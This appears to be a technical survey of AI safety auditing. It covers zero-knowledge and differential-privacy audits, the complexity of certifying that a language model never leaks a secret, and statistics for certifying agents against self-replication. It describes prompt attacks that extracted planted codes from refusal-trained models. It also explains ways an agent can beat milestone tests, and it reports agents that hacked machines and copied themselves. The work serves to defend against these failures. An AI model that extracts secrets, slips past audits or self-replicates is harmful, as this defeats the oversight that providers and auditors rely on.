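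*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a statement close to the one above for language models. The public part contains the architecture, a scoring rule, the test texts, the commitment and the claimed score. The witness contains the weights and all the network's intermediate values. The auditor sets a range of acceptable scores in advance and accepts if the proof is valid and the score falls within the range. For a safety check, the auditor could score the model on texts that test whether it refuses. The statement covers a model's predictions on fixed texts, so auditing an agent would also require including the environment's responses in the proof.

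A proof establishes less without a commitment to the model's weights. *ZK-SR117* (2026) presents a design that would let a bank prove fair-lending statistics to its supervisor. The specification calls for a separate commitment to the weights, but the implementation does not yet provide one. A valid proof therefore confirms only that some set of weights, fixed in the examiner's verification key, produced the statistic. If the bank later discloses its weights, the examiner cannot independently check that they are the same ones.

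A zero-knowledge proof also reveals whatever its statement contains. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the auditor learns the exact score. The provider could reveal less by moving the score into the witness and proving only that it lies in the acceptable range. This matters most when the score concerns a person. One score they suggest measures how improbable a single text is under the model, and an unusually low value is a common sign that the model memorised the text in training. A proof of that score would hide the weights but still disclose that someone's private text was probably in the training data.

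### Noise on a yes-or-no answer

For the differential privacy claim, Nayebi treats each run's recorded 1 or 0 as the answer to a query of sensitivity 1 and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, so a true answer of 1 might become −7.3 or 12.8. A single noisy answer reveals almost nothing about its run, but the noise averages out over many runs.

Proposition 5 allows three kinds of privacy guarantee. In the central model, a trusted curator collects the exact answers and adds the noise. In the local model, each person randomises their own answer before sharing it, so nobody else sees the exact one. The usual method for yes-or-no questions is randomised response, where each person tells the truth with a probability slightly above one half (52.5 per cent at ε = 0.1).

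The third kind is distributional privacy. The name resembles the "distributed" model that *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) lists beside the central and local ones, but the two are different. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Learning, Communication Complexity and Privacy*, define distributional privacy for cases where a sample is sensitive but the population it comes from is not. A hospital, for example, might be willing to reveal how common a disease is among people like its patients, but nothing more about the patients it happens to have. Let S and S′ be two independent samples from the same population. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples, every possible answer v meets the condition

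e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(S) = v] / Pr[M(S′) = v] ≤ e^ε.

Ordinary differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one person's data. Here the two samples may have nobody in common, so the procedure has to hide more.

Balcan and colleagues achieve this by adding noise once, to a rate measured over the whole sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the rates in two samples of size N differ by at most √(2 ln(4/δ)/N), except with probability δ. They use this bound as the sensitivity and divide it by ε to get the noise scale. For N = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.03 and the noise scale is about 0.3, which is too large for an auditor who wants to compare the rate with a cutoff of 1/4.

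Nayebi argues that the noise already on each run also gives distributional privacy, because its scale of 1/ε exceeds the scale that the theorem requires. This does not establish the distributional guarantee, because it compares noise on single runs with noise on an average. When the auditor averages 12,300 runs at ε = 0.1, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of about 0.13, whereas the method of Balcan and colleagues would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.38 at δ = 0.05.

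### Whose data the noise protects

Differential privacy protects the people whose records are in a dataset, and Proposition 5 does not specify what the records are. If the auditor invents the tasks and simulates the users, the runs contain nobody's data, so the noise protects nobody, but the auditor still needs many more runs because of it.

If each run replays a logged conversation, the noise can protect the person who wrote it from people who see only the noisy results, but not from an auditor who replays the conversation, because that auditor has already read it.

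The noise does not protect the weights either, because every run uses the same ones. A change to the weights can move the violation rate from 0 to 1, and the auditor takes enough runs to detect such a difference. Differential privacy for the weights would make the audit useless, because it would require any two models to receive the verdict "safe" with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^ε (taking δ as zero). At ε = 0.1, if a safe model passes 95 per cent of the time, a model that misbehaves in every run must pass at least 86 per cent of the time. Even at ε = 1, the weakest setting that Proposition 5 allows, the misbehaving model must pass at least 35 per cent of the time.

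People whose data was used to train the model are in a similar position. One person's text can influence the weights and, through them, every run. Noise calibrated to a change in one answer is therefore too small to protect that person, who needs protection during training.

### How privacy loss adds up

Nayebi's proof gives a privacy guarantee for one noisy answer, but the auditor collects N of them. Whether the privacy losses add up depends on whose data each answer uses.

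If every answer uses the same person's data, the privacy losses add up to Nε. With 12,300 answers at ε = 0.1, the total is 1,230, so the guarantee allows that person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^1230, which is no protection. A more careful calculation, with δ at one in a million, lowers the total only to about 190. For example, if someone asks the same yes-or-no question about one person 12,300 times, the noise averages out, and guessing "yes" when the average exceeds 1/2 is wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts.

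If the answers come from 12,300 different people, with one conversation each, each person's data affects only one answer, so their privacy loss stays at 0.1. People who contribute more conversations have less protection. Someone with 40 conversations has a total loss of 4, so including their data can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 55.

Proposition 5 does not guarantee that the answers come from different people. The environment is part of the fixed input, so if it includes a log of users' conversations, each of the N runs can draw on the whole log. To keep the privacy loss at ε, the auditor would have to divide the log by person and use each person's data in only one run.

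A curator who holds all the exact answers can avoid most of the loss of accuracy by adding noise once, to the total. If each person affects one run, the total number of violations has sensitivity 1, and noise of scale 10 is enough for ε = 0.1. With 10,000 runs, this noise typically shifts the violation rate by about 0.001, and by less than 0.003 about 95 per cent of the time.

Adding noise of the same scale to every answer requires far more runs. Laplace noise of scale 10 has a variance of 200, while the variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.25. To estimate the rate within 1/4 at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs about 1.96² × 200.25 / 0.25², or 12,300 runs. The table compares the number of runs needed for this accuracy at ε = 0.1 when each person's data enters one run.

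| Where the noise goes | Who sees the exact answers | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Auditor | about 16 |
| Once, on the total | Curator | about 130 |
| Randomised response on each answer | Only the person concerned | about 6,200 |
| Laplace noise on each answer | Only the person concerned, if they add it | about 12,300 |
| Once, on the rate, for distributional privacy with δ = 0.05 | Holder of the sample | about 126,000 |

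Adding noise to every answer makes sense when people do not trust anyone with their exact answers. In Nayebi's protocol, the auditor computes those answers itself, so the protocol adds as much noise as the local model of differential privacy without hiding the exact answers from the auditor.

### How much of the single bit survives

In Nayebi's protocol, the claim that the audit reveals a single bit holds at most for outsiders who see only the verdict. The auditor sees the agent, the environment and every run.

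The two parts of the proof conflict even when privacy only has to hold against outsiders. The auditor publishes all its random numbers to achieve zero knowledge. If these include the noise, anyone who obtains the noisy answers can subtract it and recover the exact ones, so differential privacy requires the noise to stay secret. A separate curator could add the noise and give the auditor only the noisy answers. But the auditor could then no longer run the test alone, as the empty proof requires. It would have to trust the curator or ask for a proof that the curator had calculated the answers correctly.

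A single bit can also expose a person. Suppose an agent fails if at least 2,500 of 10,000 logged conversations contain a violation. Someone who knows that exactly 2,499 of 9,999 conversations contain one can tell from the verdict whether the remaining person's conversation does too. Adding noise to the total before comparing it with the cutoff prevents this. The auditor can then publish the verdict without further loss of privacy, because no calculation on a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee. The course slides *Lecture 3* call this property resilience to post-processing.

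The committed-weights statement comes closer to what Nayebi promises. If the provider proves only that the number of violations is within the limit, the auditor learns that the hidden model passed and sees the public parts of the statement, such as the architecture and the test environment. Each further audit with new tests can reveal another bit about the weights. A provider whose model fails cannot produce a valid proof, so the auditor cannot tell a failed test from a refusal to take part.

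## Certifying that a language model never reveals a secret

Nayebi's sampling test estimates how often an agent misbehaves in an environment the auditor has fixed. An auditor who wants to know whether a model keeps a secret has to allow for users who choose their own prompts. Suppose a company gives a customer-service model an access code and trains it not to reveal it. Even if the model leaks the code in only one in a million ordinary conversations, an attacker may find a prompt that reveals it every time. Feng and Stiller, in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study what it takes to certify that no such prompt exists.

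### The setting

The model receives one prompt and gives one answer, with a limit on the length of each. It takes all its random choices from a random tape, a string of m random bits, so the prompt p and the tape r together determine the output M(p; r). Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, there is no tape and m is zero. A judge, J, is an efficient program that reads the output and returns 1 if it reveals the secret. The leak probability of a prompt is the share of tapes on which it leaks:

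q(p) = Pr[J(M(p; r)) = 1].

Certifying the model at a threshold τ means showing that q(p) ≤ τ for every permitted prompt p. If τ is zero, the model must not reveal the secret on any tape for any permitted prompt.

The auditor has full descriptions of the model and the judge, including the weights, so the difficulties below arise even when nothing is hidden from the auditor. The judge can catch any paraphrase, translation or encoding of the secret that an efficient program can recognise. Because it reads only the output, it also counts it as a leak when the model repeats a secret that the user typed in, so the auditor has to exclude prompts that contain the secret from the permitted set.

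### One leak is easy to check

An auditor given a prompt and a tape that produce a leak can confirm it by running the model once. The problem of deciding whether any prompt causes a leak is therefore in NP, and Feng and Stiller prove that it is NP-complete. Their proof adapts the earlier agent that guesses a solution to a formula. The user instead supplies the truth values in the prompt, and the model prints the secret if they satisfy the formula.

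The weights need not change with the formula. Feng and Stiller also describe a single idealised transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that reads the formula from a fixed opening part of the prompt, while the user writes the rest. Informally, if a model can follow the instruction "give the code only to someone who solves this puzzle", then certifying that it never reveals the code means showing that the puzzle has no solution.

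Certifying that no prompt makes a model leak its secret is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. For an unsafe model, a leaking prompt is that proof. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no system of short, easily checked certificates covers every safe model. This also limits the zero-knowledge proofs that keep the weights in the witness. A provider could prove that its hidden model leaked nothing on 300 chosen prompts, but it may have no short witness for the claim that no prompt causes a leak.

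These hardness results are conditional. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, an efficient algorithm could certify any model in this setting at τ = 0. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026.

### Why tolerating a small risk makes certification harder

A provider might claim only that each prompt leaks with probability at most 1 per cent. This claim is weaker than "never" but harder to certify exactly. An auditor can refute "never" with a single leaking tape, but to refute "at most 1 per cent" they have to know how many of the 2^m tapes leak. A prompt could exceed the limit by just one tape, an excess too small to detect with any feasible sample.

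Such counting questions belong to the class PP (probabilistic polynomial time), which contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of all random tapes make an efficient program output yes. A majority of one tape is enough, whereas BPP requires a clear majority. For a given prompt, deciding whether the leak probability exceeds a fixed threshold such as 1 per cent is PP-complete.

Certifying that no prompt makes the model leak the secret more often than a set threshold is co-NP^PP-complete. The superscript means that the checker can get instant answers to PP questions. A prompt that exceeds the threshold still refutes the provider's claim, but the checker needs one of those answers to confirm that the prompt exceeds it. This certification problem is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

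The reduction divides a formula's variables between the user and the tape. In the formula "(x or y₁) and (x or y₂)", for example, the prompt sets x, the tape sets y₁ and y₂, and the model leaks if the formula is true. The prompt that makes x true leaks on every tape, while the prompt that makes x false leaks only on the quarter of tapes where y₁ and y₂ are both true. Deciding whether some prompt leaks with probability above 1/2 is therefore equivalent to deciding whether some choice of x satisfies the formula for most choices of y, a problem already known to be NP^PP-complete. Extra coin flips move the threshold. For example, if the model leaks only when an additional coin lands heads, every leak probability halves and the threshold becomes 1/4.

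### What a promise gap changes

Suppose the auditor may assume that either some prompt leaks with probability above 15 per cent or every prompt leaks with probability at most 5 per cent. The auditor then no longer has to count tapes exactly, and can instead run a suspicious prompt on 400 fresh tapes and check whether it leaks on more than 10 per cent of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the result is wrong with probability at most e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, and more runs reduce this quickly.

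Someone still has to supply the prompt to be tested. With the gap, deciding whether a violating prompt exists is complete for the promise version of the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur). Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may lie, offers a prompt. Arthur, who is efficient and can flip coins, tests it by sampling. If Merlin offers only harmless prompts, Arthur learns nothing about the others.

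With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. An auditor who can only send prompts and read the answers has no general way to avoid testing every prompt, because the model might leak on the only one left untested. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states the same limit and concludes that verification is practical only if the permitted prompts follow a structured rule, so that a method can cover them without listing each one.

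### Models that are easier to certify

Counting is also unnecessary if the model computes a short table of possible answers with their probabilities and then makes one random draw from it, because the auditor can add up the probabilities of the answers that leak the secret. But a model that gives short answers may not compute such a table. If it samples a chain of reasoning before it answers "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" is a sum over all the chains it might have written. Feng and Stiller show that the full co-NP^PP hardness can return when sampled tokens feed later computation. Even with a table, the auditor still has to search over prompts.

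| Claim to certify | For one supplied prompt | For every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No leak, greedy decoding | One run | co-NP-complete |
| No leak on any random tape | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Leak probability at most a fixed threshold, such as 1% | PP-complete | co-NP^PP-complete |
| The same, with a promise gap | Sampling is enough | Complete for promise-coMA, the complement of promise-MA |
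| The same, with one draw from a computed table and no gap | Addition | co-NP-complete |

Searching for a prompt that leaks the secret is easy for some simple networks. In a transformer, an attention head gives each token a weight and a value, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Suppose a model with greedy decoding has one head, which covers the whole prompt, and the model leaks the secret when the average exceeds 0.5. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens with two options each, the auditor does not have to try all 2^1000 possible prompts.

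The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum of weight × (value − 0.5) over all tokens is above zero. A token with weight 2 and value 0.9 adds 0.8 to the sum, and a token with weight 3 and value 0.3 subtracts 0.6. Since these contributions do not depend on one another, the auditor can find the highest possible sum by picking the token with the larger contribution at each position. If that sum is zero or less, no prompt leaks.

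The method still works if earlier layers mix nearby tokens. If three local layers each let a position draw on itself and the two positions before it, the value at each position depends on at most seven tokens. The auditor goes through the prompt from left to right and keeps the best total for every possible combination of the last six tokens. Feng and Stiller prove that this takes polynomial time if the vocabulary is fixed and the window grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. The fixed vocabulary matters in practice because two possible tokens give only 64 combinations of six, while 100,000 possible tokens give 10^30.

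### Two global layers are enough to make it hard

The method fails if the model has two layers that each cover the whole prompt, even with one head per layer. Feng and Stiller show this with MAX-CUT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be split into two groups with at least K links between them.

The user's part of the prompt has one bit per point, which assigns the point to a group. Filler tokens follow, two for each pair of points. In the first layer, the head at each filler token attends mainly to the bits of its own two points. If the network links those points, the two filler values add up to about 0.021 when the bits differ and about 0.020 when they match. Unlinked pairs contribute zero. The second layer averages all the filler values, which gives the number of links that cross between the groups, and the model leaks if at least K do. Finding a leaking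 prompt therefore solves MAX-CUT. The score stays clearly above or below the cutoff, so the hardness does not depend on very precise arithmetic.

Removing the limit on prompt length makes the problem even harder. For transformers with one simplified kind of attention, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that verification is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. Positive results are scarce, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers.

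Current language models typically have dozens of layers, many of which cover the whole text, so the easy method does not apply to them. The MAX-CUT proof shows that no efficient method works for every model of this kind unless P equals NP. It does not show that any particular trained model is hard to certify, and a trained model may have structure that an auditor could exploit.

### Planted secrets and complete sets of prompts

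To measure how often limited testing misses a leak, Feng and Stiller planted secrets in two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each secret was an invented 16-character code with a project label. They trained the models to know the codes and to refuse requests for them, with three levels of refusal training. They used eight codes at each level for each model, which gave 48 pairs of a secret and a model version.

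For each pair, they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four parts: the story around the request, the request itself, the form of the answer and the circumstances attached to it. They ran every prompt with greedy decoding. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the whole code, directly or in base64, a common way of writing data as text.

Testing the complete set of prompts showed which pairs leaked. When the prompts were run one at a time, 30 of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt, including 23 of the 24 pairs with the larger model and 7 of the 24 with the smaller one. The original models, which had never seen the codes, did not leak. Many pairs leaked rarely. Thirteen of the 30 leaked on at most seven prompts, and four of those leaked on exactly one, although one pair leaked on 722.

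Suppose an auditor sees only 256 of the 4,096 recorded answers, chosen at random. If w of the prompts leak, the chance of missing all of them is

C(4096 − w, 256) / C(4096, 256),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one leaking prompt, this is 93.75 per cent. Averaged over the 30 leaking pairs, it is 41.06 per cent, so the auditor would expect to clear about 12 of them. To catch a pair with 95 per cent probability, the auditor needs 569 answers if 20 prompts leak, 1,426 if seven leak and 3,892 if only one does.

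If none of 256 sampled prompts leaks the secret, then at 95 per cent confidence at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak it. The 3/n rule gives a similar bound. This doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker needs only one prompt that leaks the secret.

Feng and Stiller tried choosing answers with a rule that favours prompts similar to those that have already leaked. With 256 answers per pair, this typically found 27.55 per cent of the leaking prompts, compared with 6.25 per cent for random selection. But it found no leaks in 43.33 per cent of the leaking pairs, because the rule cannot guide the selection until a first leak has been found.

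They also ran an automated attack that mutates and recombines prompts on a larger collection of 423 pairs. On average, 82.21 per cent of the secrets remained unrecovered after 16 queries per pair, and 51.13 per cent after 256. An auditor who stopped at 16 queries would have missed many secrets that the same attack later found. The attack also had an advantage over an outsider, because it scored each answer by its overlap with the true code.

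### The same prompt in a batch and alone

Companies that run language models usually process several users' prompts together in a batch, so Feng and Stiller ran all 4,096 prompts for each pair again in batches of eight. The verdict changed for one of the 48 pairs. In that pair, a version of Qwen3-8B with the most refusal training leaked the secret on one prompt in the batched run and on none when the prompts ran alone.

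The individual results differed more than the verdicts. The number of leaks was almost the same whether prompts were run in batches (2,489) or one at a time (2,485), but of the 2,658 cases that leaked in at least one run, 342 leaked in only one. When Feng and Stiller repeated the single-prompt run in the same order, every output matched. The comparison between batched and single prompts does not isolate the effect of batch size, because the two runs also used different software.

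Batch size can change a model's output even under greedy decoding, because it can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and the tiny difference that results can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a graphics chip returns identical bits when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the lab attributes most of the variation in commercial services to changing server load, which changes the batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the chips can also change the answers.

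Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. It rarely did in the three small models tested. Automatic scoring flagged 63 possible changes in behaviour, but manual review confirmed only 17, an overall rate of about 0.16 per cent. In a rerun of 55 batch-sensitive cases, 22 changed under the standard software and none under a version designed to make results independent of the batch.

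These rates are low, but a single leak would invalidate a certificate that no prompt reveals the secret. An auditor should therefore test the model under the batch settings that customers will get, as Kadadekar recommends. The provider's commitment would then have to cover the serving software and batch settings too.

### From 4,096 prompts to a deployed model

The experiments show that after refusal training a model can still leak a secret in response to only a handful of phrasings, and that hundreds of clean answers are weak evidence against such a leak. The 41 per cent figure does not carry over to commercial models, because it depends on how many prompts leaked in these 30 pairs. Feng and Stiller obtained the pairs from two models of one family, with artificial secrets and one training run per version.

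Even a complete check covers only the prompts in the set. The pair whose verdict changed with batching passed the single-prompt check on all 4,096 prompts, but the automated attack recovered its code with other prompts, which shows that the model still contained the code. The attack also ran prompts in batches, so batching may have contributed to the different result.

Deployed models also usually sample their answers, whereas these tests used greedy decoding. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often the decision to refuse changes when a model receives the same prompt again. The average rate was 7.8 per cent at temperature 0, the setting for greedy decoding, and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1, where the model samples. A model that only occasionally leaks the secret in response to a prompt will probably pass a single test of that prompt, but an attacker can keep sending the prompt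 until the model leaks.

A provider can avoid the search over prompts by placing a filter after the model. The filter runs the judge on every answer and replaces any that the judge counts as a leak with a fixed harmless one. As Feng and Stiller point out, no prompt can then produce an output that the judge counts as a leak. The auditor must confirm that the filter is correct and that every answer passes through it, which is far easier than certifying the model. The guarantee covers only leaks that the judge can recognise in a single answer. A user could still extract a 16-character code by asking for one character in each of 16 conversations, because no single answer would contain the code.

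## How many failure-free test runs certify an agent

In tests for dangerous abilities, a run is failure-free if the agent never succeeds at the dangerous step, such as copying itself to another server, even if it tries. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls a record of only such runs a clean sheet, and works out how much it proves about an agent that can try many times.

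Evidence from whole runs gives less assurance as the number of tries grows. To keep the risk of at least one success in 1,000 tries below 1 per cent, an auditor must show that a single try succeeds less than about once in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 300,000 clean runs, which few auditors could complete for tasks that last hours.

Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tried to reduce the testing needed by dividing each task into milestones. In one task, the agent had to download Bitcoin software, create a wallet and generate an address. The auditor tests each milestone separately, starting the agent from a state in which someone has already completed the earlier ones. This can save many runs because the probabilities of passing each milestone multiply. An agent with a 10 per cent chance at each of four milestones gets through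 all four without a failure only once in 10,000 runs. Showing directly that the rate is this low would take tens of thousands of runs, but a few dozen tests per milestone are enough to show that each chance is about 10 per cent or less.

### Attempts, checkpoints and resets

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent must pass k milestones in a fixed order, and that an attempt at milestone i succeeds with probability pᵢ. In deployment the agent has a budget of B attempts, each at a single milestone. It moves on to the next milestone after a success and returns to its last checkpoint after a failure.

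The position of the checkpoints determines how much progress an agent loses when it fails. Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start. This might happen if a cloud provider deletes the agent's account after each suspicious action. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt. An agent that still has its files and accounts after a mistake is closer to full retention.

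Under full reset, the agent can finish only by passing all k milestones in an unbroken run. The last success in that run can fall on attempt k, k + 1 or any later attempt up to B, which gives B − k + 1 possibilities. Each has a probability of at most p₁p₂⋯pₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

Pr[the agent finishes within B attempts] ≤ (B − k + 1) · p₁p₂⋯pₖ.

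Under full retention, the successes can be spread out. The agent passes the first milestone on some attempt, the second on some later attempt, and so on. Each way of finishing therefore corresponds to a choice of k attempts out of B, and the bound becomes

Pr[the agent finishes within B attempts] ≤ C(B, k) · p₁p₂⋯pₖ,

where C(B, k), or "B choose k", is the number of such choices. With four milestones and 100 attempts, the multiplier is 97 under full reset and 3,921,225 under full retention.

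If checkpoints at only some milestones divide the task into s segments, the multiplier is C(B − k + s, s). It lies between the full-reset multiplier, where s = 1, and the full-retention multiplier, where s = k.

### What forty clean tests certify

Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. The auditor wants to certify that it will finish the task with a probability of at most 1 per cent, using a procedure that wrongly certifies an unsafe agent at most 2.5 per cent of the time (97.5 per cent confidence). The calculation has four steps:

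1. An agent with success probabilities p₁ to p₄ fails all 40 tests with probability (1 − p₁)¹⁰(1 − p₂)¹⁰(1 − p₃)¹⁰(1 − p₄)¹⁰.
2. The auditor rules out every combination of probabilities for which this is below 2.5 per cent.
3. Among the remaining combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four are equal. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 8.8 per cent, and a product of about 1 in 16,600.
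4. Under full reset, the auditor multiplies this product by B − 3. The result stays below 1 per cent up to B = 169.

Under full retention, the multiplier C(B, 4) is 126 for nine attempts and 210 for ten. The limit is 166, so the simple bound certifies only nine attempts. With equal probabilities, an exact calculation gives a 0.82 per cent chance of at least four successes, the number needed to finish, in ten attempts and a 1.2 per cent chance in eleven. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that equal probabilities are the worst case here, so the record certifies exactly ten attempts. To finish within ten attempts, the agent can fail only six times.

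Under the simple bound, a single checkpoint halfway through the task reduces the certified budget from 169 attempts to 20. An auditor who does not know how much progress a failure erases should therefore assume that it erases none.

The figure of 169 is slightly lower than it needs to be. The simple bound treats every attempt as a possible start of a successful run, but under full reset a run can start only after a failure has sent the agent back. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for this raises the certified number to 185 attempts, the most this method can certify from these tests. If we instead count complete runs from the start, each ending at the first failure or at completion, the limit is 166.

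Extra tests help much more under full reset than under full retention. With 20 clean tests per milestone instead of 10, the simple bound certifies 2,427 attempts under full reset, while the exact limit under full retention rises only from 10 to 19.

### How many tests, and at which milestones

The auditor can also start from a budget and calculate the number of tests. Let ε be the acceptable risk and α the acceptable chance of a wrong certificate. When ε is small and B is large, the total number of clean tests the auditor needs is about

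- ln(1/α) · (B/ε)^(1/k) under full reset,
- ln(1/α) · B / (k! ε)^(1/k) under full retention.

With four milestones, a budget 16 times as large requires twice as many tests under full reset and 16 times as many under full retention. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can use fewer tests in the limit of rare risks, even if the auditor chooses each test based on earlier results. The table applies their formulas to four milestones and a million attempts, with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 and 97.5 per cent confidence.

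| Where the agent's progress is safe | Total clean tests | Growth with the budget B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (full reset) | about 1,200 | fourth root of B |
| After milestone 3 | about 8,000, none at milestone 4 | cube root of B |
| After milestone 2 | about 31,000 | square root of B |
| After every milestone (full retention) | about 16 million | proportional to B |

In the second row, the best plan leaves the last milestone untested. An agent that passes the third milestone and cannot lose that progress will almost certainly pass the fourth within a million attempts, even if each attempt has only a small chance, so the fourth milestone's difficulty adds almost no protection. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a segment free, and call a segment active if the agent will probably not complete it within the budget.

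The paper proves that, in the limit, an auditor who wants to use as few tests as possible must divide them equally among the milestones in active segments and use almost none on the rest. If the split is uneven, an agent that is only fairly good at the milestones with few tests can more easily pass. In the example with 40 tests, giving 25 to the first milestone and five to each of the others would cut the full-reset budget from 169 attempts to 60. At small budgets, the best split can be slightly uneven.

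The auditor has to set the milestones and the number of tests before seeing any results. If the agent succeeds at a milestone even once, the certificate is void, and the stated confidence level would not hold if the auditor then dropped that milestone.

### The evaluation behind the example

The forty clean tests come from a real evaluation. Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on tasks related to self-proliferation, such as setting up infrastructure or acquiring resources. On a task called "Implement paper", both models failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four milestones. The researchers reported that the probability of a complete run succeeding was below 1 in 2,700.

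That figure is a Bayesian credible bound. It first assumes that every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates on the test results. The certificates for 169 and 10 attempts need no such starting assumption. Phuong and colleagues made no claim about repeated attempts, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their reanalysis as conditional on the tests being independent, the evaluators having fixed the number of tests in advance, and the success probabilities carrying over to deployment.

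The record is also weak evidence about current models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports agents that broke into other machines and set up working copies of themselves there. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the component tasks of self-replication separately. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

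Multiplying probabilities loses most of its benefit when the agent succeeds at the early stages. Suppose an auditor knows that an agent always passes the first two of four milestones, and so plans ten tests at each of the other two. If all 20 are clean, the product of the two remaining probabilities could still be as high as 2.8 per cent, so the auditor cannot certify that the risk is at most 1 per cent even for one run through the task.

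To certify 169 attempts under full reset again, the auditor would need 138 clean tests at each of the two remaining milestones, or 276 in total instead of the original 40. This already accounts for the attempts the agent spends repeating the easy steps. Each try at the third milestone takes at least three attempts, so 169 attempts allow at most 56 tries.

### When success rates in deployment are higher

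All these certificates rest on an assumption that the audit does not test. In deployment, the agent's next attempt at a milestone must be no more likely to succeed than an attempt from the prepared state. This must hold for any deployment history, including the agent's memory, its tools, any help from users and the results of every earlier attempt. The agent may change its strategy as long as its chance of success does not exceed this limit. It must also have no way to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route.

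An agent that learns from its mistakes can violate the assumption. Suppose it always fails its first attempt at a milestone, reads the error message and always succeeds on the second. If every test allows one attempt from a fresh state, the agent fails all of them, however many the auditor runs. In deployment under full retention, it completes four milestones in eight attempts. The auditor could detect this behaviour by allowing several attempts in a row, or by including a log of earlier failures in the prepared state.

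An experiment suggests that alternative routes matter. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared milestone estimates with the results of complete runs on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times from the start and tested each milestone 100 times. When success required the agent to submit every intermediate answer in the right order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5 per cent interval for one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated success.

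The agents had found solutions that did not follow the planned sequence, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which favour the method. The researchers expect a larger error on work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can often fix the faults in any order. The experiments show that the error goes in the dangerous direction, but they measured success rates well above zero, so they do not show how large it would be for an agent with no failures in testing.

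Even with a fixed sequence and no learning, a hidden common cause can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a task has two milestones, the agent keeps its progress, and it must get past the same network filter to reach each one. Someone has misconfigured the filter in one deployment out of ten, so every attempt there succeeds, while every attempt in the other nine fails. If each test uses a fresh copy of the environment with the same one-in-ten chance of a misconfigured filter, the auditor correctly measures a 10 per cent success rate at each milestone.

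Multiplying the two rates gives a 1 per cent chance that the agent finishes in two attempts. The true chance is 10 per cent, because the filter that let the agent through the first milestone also lets it through the second. The measured averages are right, but the assumption fails after the first success, when the agent's chance at the second milestone rises from 10 to 100 per cent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show why the cap must hold after every history, not only on average.

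With four milestones the error is much larger. If the common cause is present in 8.8 per cent of deployments, 40 independent tests will all be clean 2.5 per cent of the time, so 40 clean tests cannot rule out that rate at 97.5 per cent confidence. At that rate the agent finishes the task in 8.8 per cent of deployments, but multiplying the four milestone rates gives 0.006 per cent.

Engineers face the same problem with safety systems that have backup components. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) studied how to infer the reliability of software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power stations, from tests of its parts. They did not assume that the parts fail independently, because programs written separately can share a fault, for example from a mistake in the specification. For a system that fails only when all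 its parts fail together, they found that N failure-free tests in total, divided among the parts in any way, support the same bound on its probability of failure on demand as N failure-free tests of the whole system.

An agent that must pass every milestone to complete a task is like a system that fails only when every component fails. If an auditor cannot rule out a common cause of success across milestones, they should therefore count the 40 clean tests as 40 clean runs of the whole task. Those runs put an upper limit of about 9 per cent on the chance of success in one run. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 370 clean tests. Certifying an agent that can learn over many attempts would also require evidence about how its chance of success changes.

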